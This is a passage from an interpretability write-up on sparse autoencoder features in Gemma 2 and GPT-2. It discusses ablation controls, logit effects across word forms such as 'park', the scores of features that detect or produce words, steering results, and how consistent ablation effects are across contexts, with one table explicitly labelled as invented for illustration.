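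Two choices favour the selected features. The researchers judged both features in a pair by the token that the selected feature promotes most, which there is little reason to expect the control to affect. They also tested each pair on the text where the selected feature fires most strongly, while the control only had to be active there. They don't report matching the features on activation strength, which determines how much ablation subtracts. They did match them on decoder length, but this has no effect in Gemma Scope, where all decoder directions have length 1.

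The researchers also compared the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, so they didn't have to choose a token to measure. Deleting the selected features still changed the predictions far more than deleting the comparison features did. This supports the claim that the selected features have a real effect, although their stronger activation could account for some of the gap.

### What one token's logit leaves out

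Both sets of ablations measure the logit of a single token. They show that a feature affects a word, but not whether it acts on the word's other forms or on a meaning. Deleting a "park" feature would lower the "park" logit under all four interpretations, so a drop in that logit can't distinguish between them.

The missing measurement is the change in the logits of the whole "park" set. A researcher could run the model on "The park was closed, so we looked for another", delete the feature at "park", and read the logits at the end of the sentence. The model already computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the additional readings would take almost no extra compute. For a word that the tokenizer splits, the researcher would add up the log-probabilities of its pieces instead.

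The measurement needs a control for similarity between tokens. If we ignore the later layers and the final normalization, subtracting a feature at the position of the prediction changes the logit of token $t$ by

$$\Delta_t \approx -z_i\,(d_i \cdot u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses to score $t$. If the vectors for "park" and "parks" are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.7, then a direction that points only at "park" will lower "parks" by 70 per cent as much. A drop for "parks" could therefore come from a feature that concerns only the singular.

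The invented results below include such a control. In the column headed "Only 'park'", the researcher subtracts a direction that points at that one token, scaled to lower its logit by 2.

| Token | Only "park" | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| park | -2.0 | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| parks | -1.4 | -1.9 | -1.8 |
| parking | -0.9 | -1.7 | -0.3 |
| Parker | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.2 |
| spark | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
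| playground | -0.4 | -0.4 | -1.5 |
| Recreation | -0.3 | -0.3 | -0.4 |
| parque | -0.6 | -0.6 | -1.6 |

All three columns show -2.0 for "park", so a test that measured only that word could not distinguish them. Feature A lowers "parks" and "parking" more than the control does and leaves the other words at the control's level, as the lexical reading predicts. Feature B lowers "playground" and "parque" much more than the control and has little effect on "parking", so it fits the conceptual reading.

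Solinsky and Pakhomov changed plural features and scored the effect on 367 verbs at once. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Liu and Deng report a comparable score for the forms of a word.

A feature could have effects that don't show up even in a full set of logits. Liu and Deng also looked for features that direct attention, by calculating how each decoder direction would affect the next layer's attention block. In 93 to 100 per cent of pairs, deleting a feature that seemed to direct attention changed the attention pattern more than deleting its matched control. A "park" feature might help the model find an earlier mention of the park without making the word "park" more likely.

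### Features that detect words and features that produce them

The "park" table would work better for some features than for others. Arad and colleagues scored features separately on what they detect and what they produce. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much strong steering raises the highest-ranked token on the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

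In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Early cross-form features, such as those that Cho and colleagues found in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, would therefore probably have little direct effect on the logits of their own words. Their effects on later features might be more informative.

One feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B promotes "hair", "Hair" and "hairs", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Its output score is 0.81, but its input score is 0, meaning that none of the tokens it fires on most strongly are among those it promotes. So although the tokens it promotes make it look like a cross-form feature, there is no evidence that it fires on any form of "hair".

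A few features scored fairly high on both measures, and these are the most relevant to word forms. Four of the published examples are:

| Forms on the list | Other tokens on the list | Word that steering produced |
|---|---|---|
| have, has, had | been, Dutch "hebben", Greek "έχουν" | been |
| enter, entered, entry | into | into |
| contact, contacts | lenses, German "Kontakt" | lenses |
| mission, missions | statement, Impossible, Viejo | statement |

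Steering with the "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" over and over, as if continuing from the word "contact", rather than write about contact. We would expect this if the feature's role is to pass the identity of the word just read to later layers.

"Lenses" is not evidence for the association reading, because that reading is about the words that make a feature fire, and any feature that identifies "contact" could promote the words that usually follow it. But the promoted words can be informative. The "mission" feature promotes "statement", "Impossible" and "Viejo", which continue the name of a company document, a film series and a city in California. We would not expect a feature for the concept of a mission to promote all three, so this list favours the lexical reading.

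The "have" list includes "hebben" and "έχουν", which both mean "have", and English spelling can't explain the Greek word. But that word comes from the decoder direction, like the foreign verbs that Solinsky and Pakhomov's feature promotes, so it doesn't show that the feature fires on Greek text.

To check the pattern more widely, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of lift) between each feature's top token and the words that steering produced. This value was higher for features with high input scores, as expected if those features promote the words that follow. The check covered only 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

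A similar test would work for "park". If steering with a "park" feature produced "ranger" and "bench", the feature would probably represent the green space. If it also produced "lot", as in "parking lot", it would represent more than one form and more than one meaning.

The distinction also helps explain why steering often fails. Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 short prompts by up to 20 tokens and counted how many words from the feature's list appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 words per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Part of this gain is expected, because the output score and the count use the same list. On AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, selecting features by output score raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The paper's claim of a two- to threefold improvement is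 correct relative to an earlier group's results, but not relative to its own unfiltered run. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives another reason not to infer a feature's effect from its rank on other measures. In its experiments, half of a set of top-ranked features was replaced with random picks that included lower-ranked ones, and some of the mixed sets steered the model better than the original.

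### The same deletion in different contexts

A table of logit changes from one sentence might not hold for the next. The direction that ablation subtracts is always the same, but the later layers combine it with whatever else the text contains. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect varies. They deleted the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the logits of all tokens each time. If $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are the changes in two of $n$ contexts, the average agreement is

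$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos(\Delta_a, \Delta_b)$$

A value near 1 means the deletion pushes the predictions in nearly the same direction every time. A value near 0 has several possible causes, so the researchers also tested whether the changes formed a few clusters or varied along only a few directions.

One study used three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features studied came from a test in which changing a set of features should change the model's answer about which country a city is in, for example from France to Japan. Among the features with enough contexts to analyse, the effect followed a single direction for only 5 of 7,715 in the first SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the second and 6 of 1,750 in the third. Another 14.0, 36.3 and 30.3 per cent of the features, respectively, showed a looser pattern, usually with several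 directions.

Another 239 features were active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, but only three of them affected the logits in a single direction. In one task, the prompt pairs groups of words with labels, and the model has to give the right label. Deleting nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while deleting nine similarly active controls left it at about 94 per cent. A feature can therefore be important even if its effect on the logits changes with every prompt, as it must if the word to be copied changes.

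Hoang and colleagues did not study word-form features, and their categories depend on cutoffs they chose. A feature for "triangle" may well behave more consistently than one for a country, since it has fewer related facts to affect. But their results are a good reason to repeat the "park" measurement in many sentences and report the spread as well as the average.

The method could also help with words that have two meanings. If a "park" feature is lexical, deleting it might lower the logit for "playground" in texts about green spaces and for "garage" in texts about cars, producing two clusters of logit changes. Only 12 of the country features across all three SAEs showed separate clusters of this kind, but those features would not be expected to switch between two senses of one word. Clusters can also come from differences in topic or phrasing, so the test would need sentences that vary the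 sense of "park" while keeping the rest of the wording as similar as possible.
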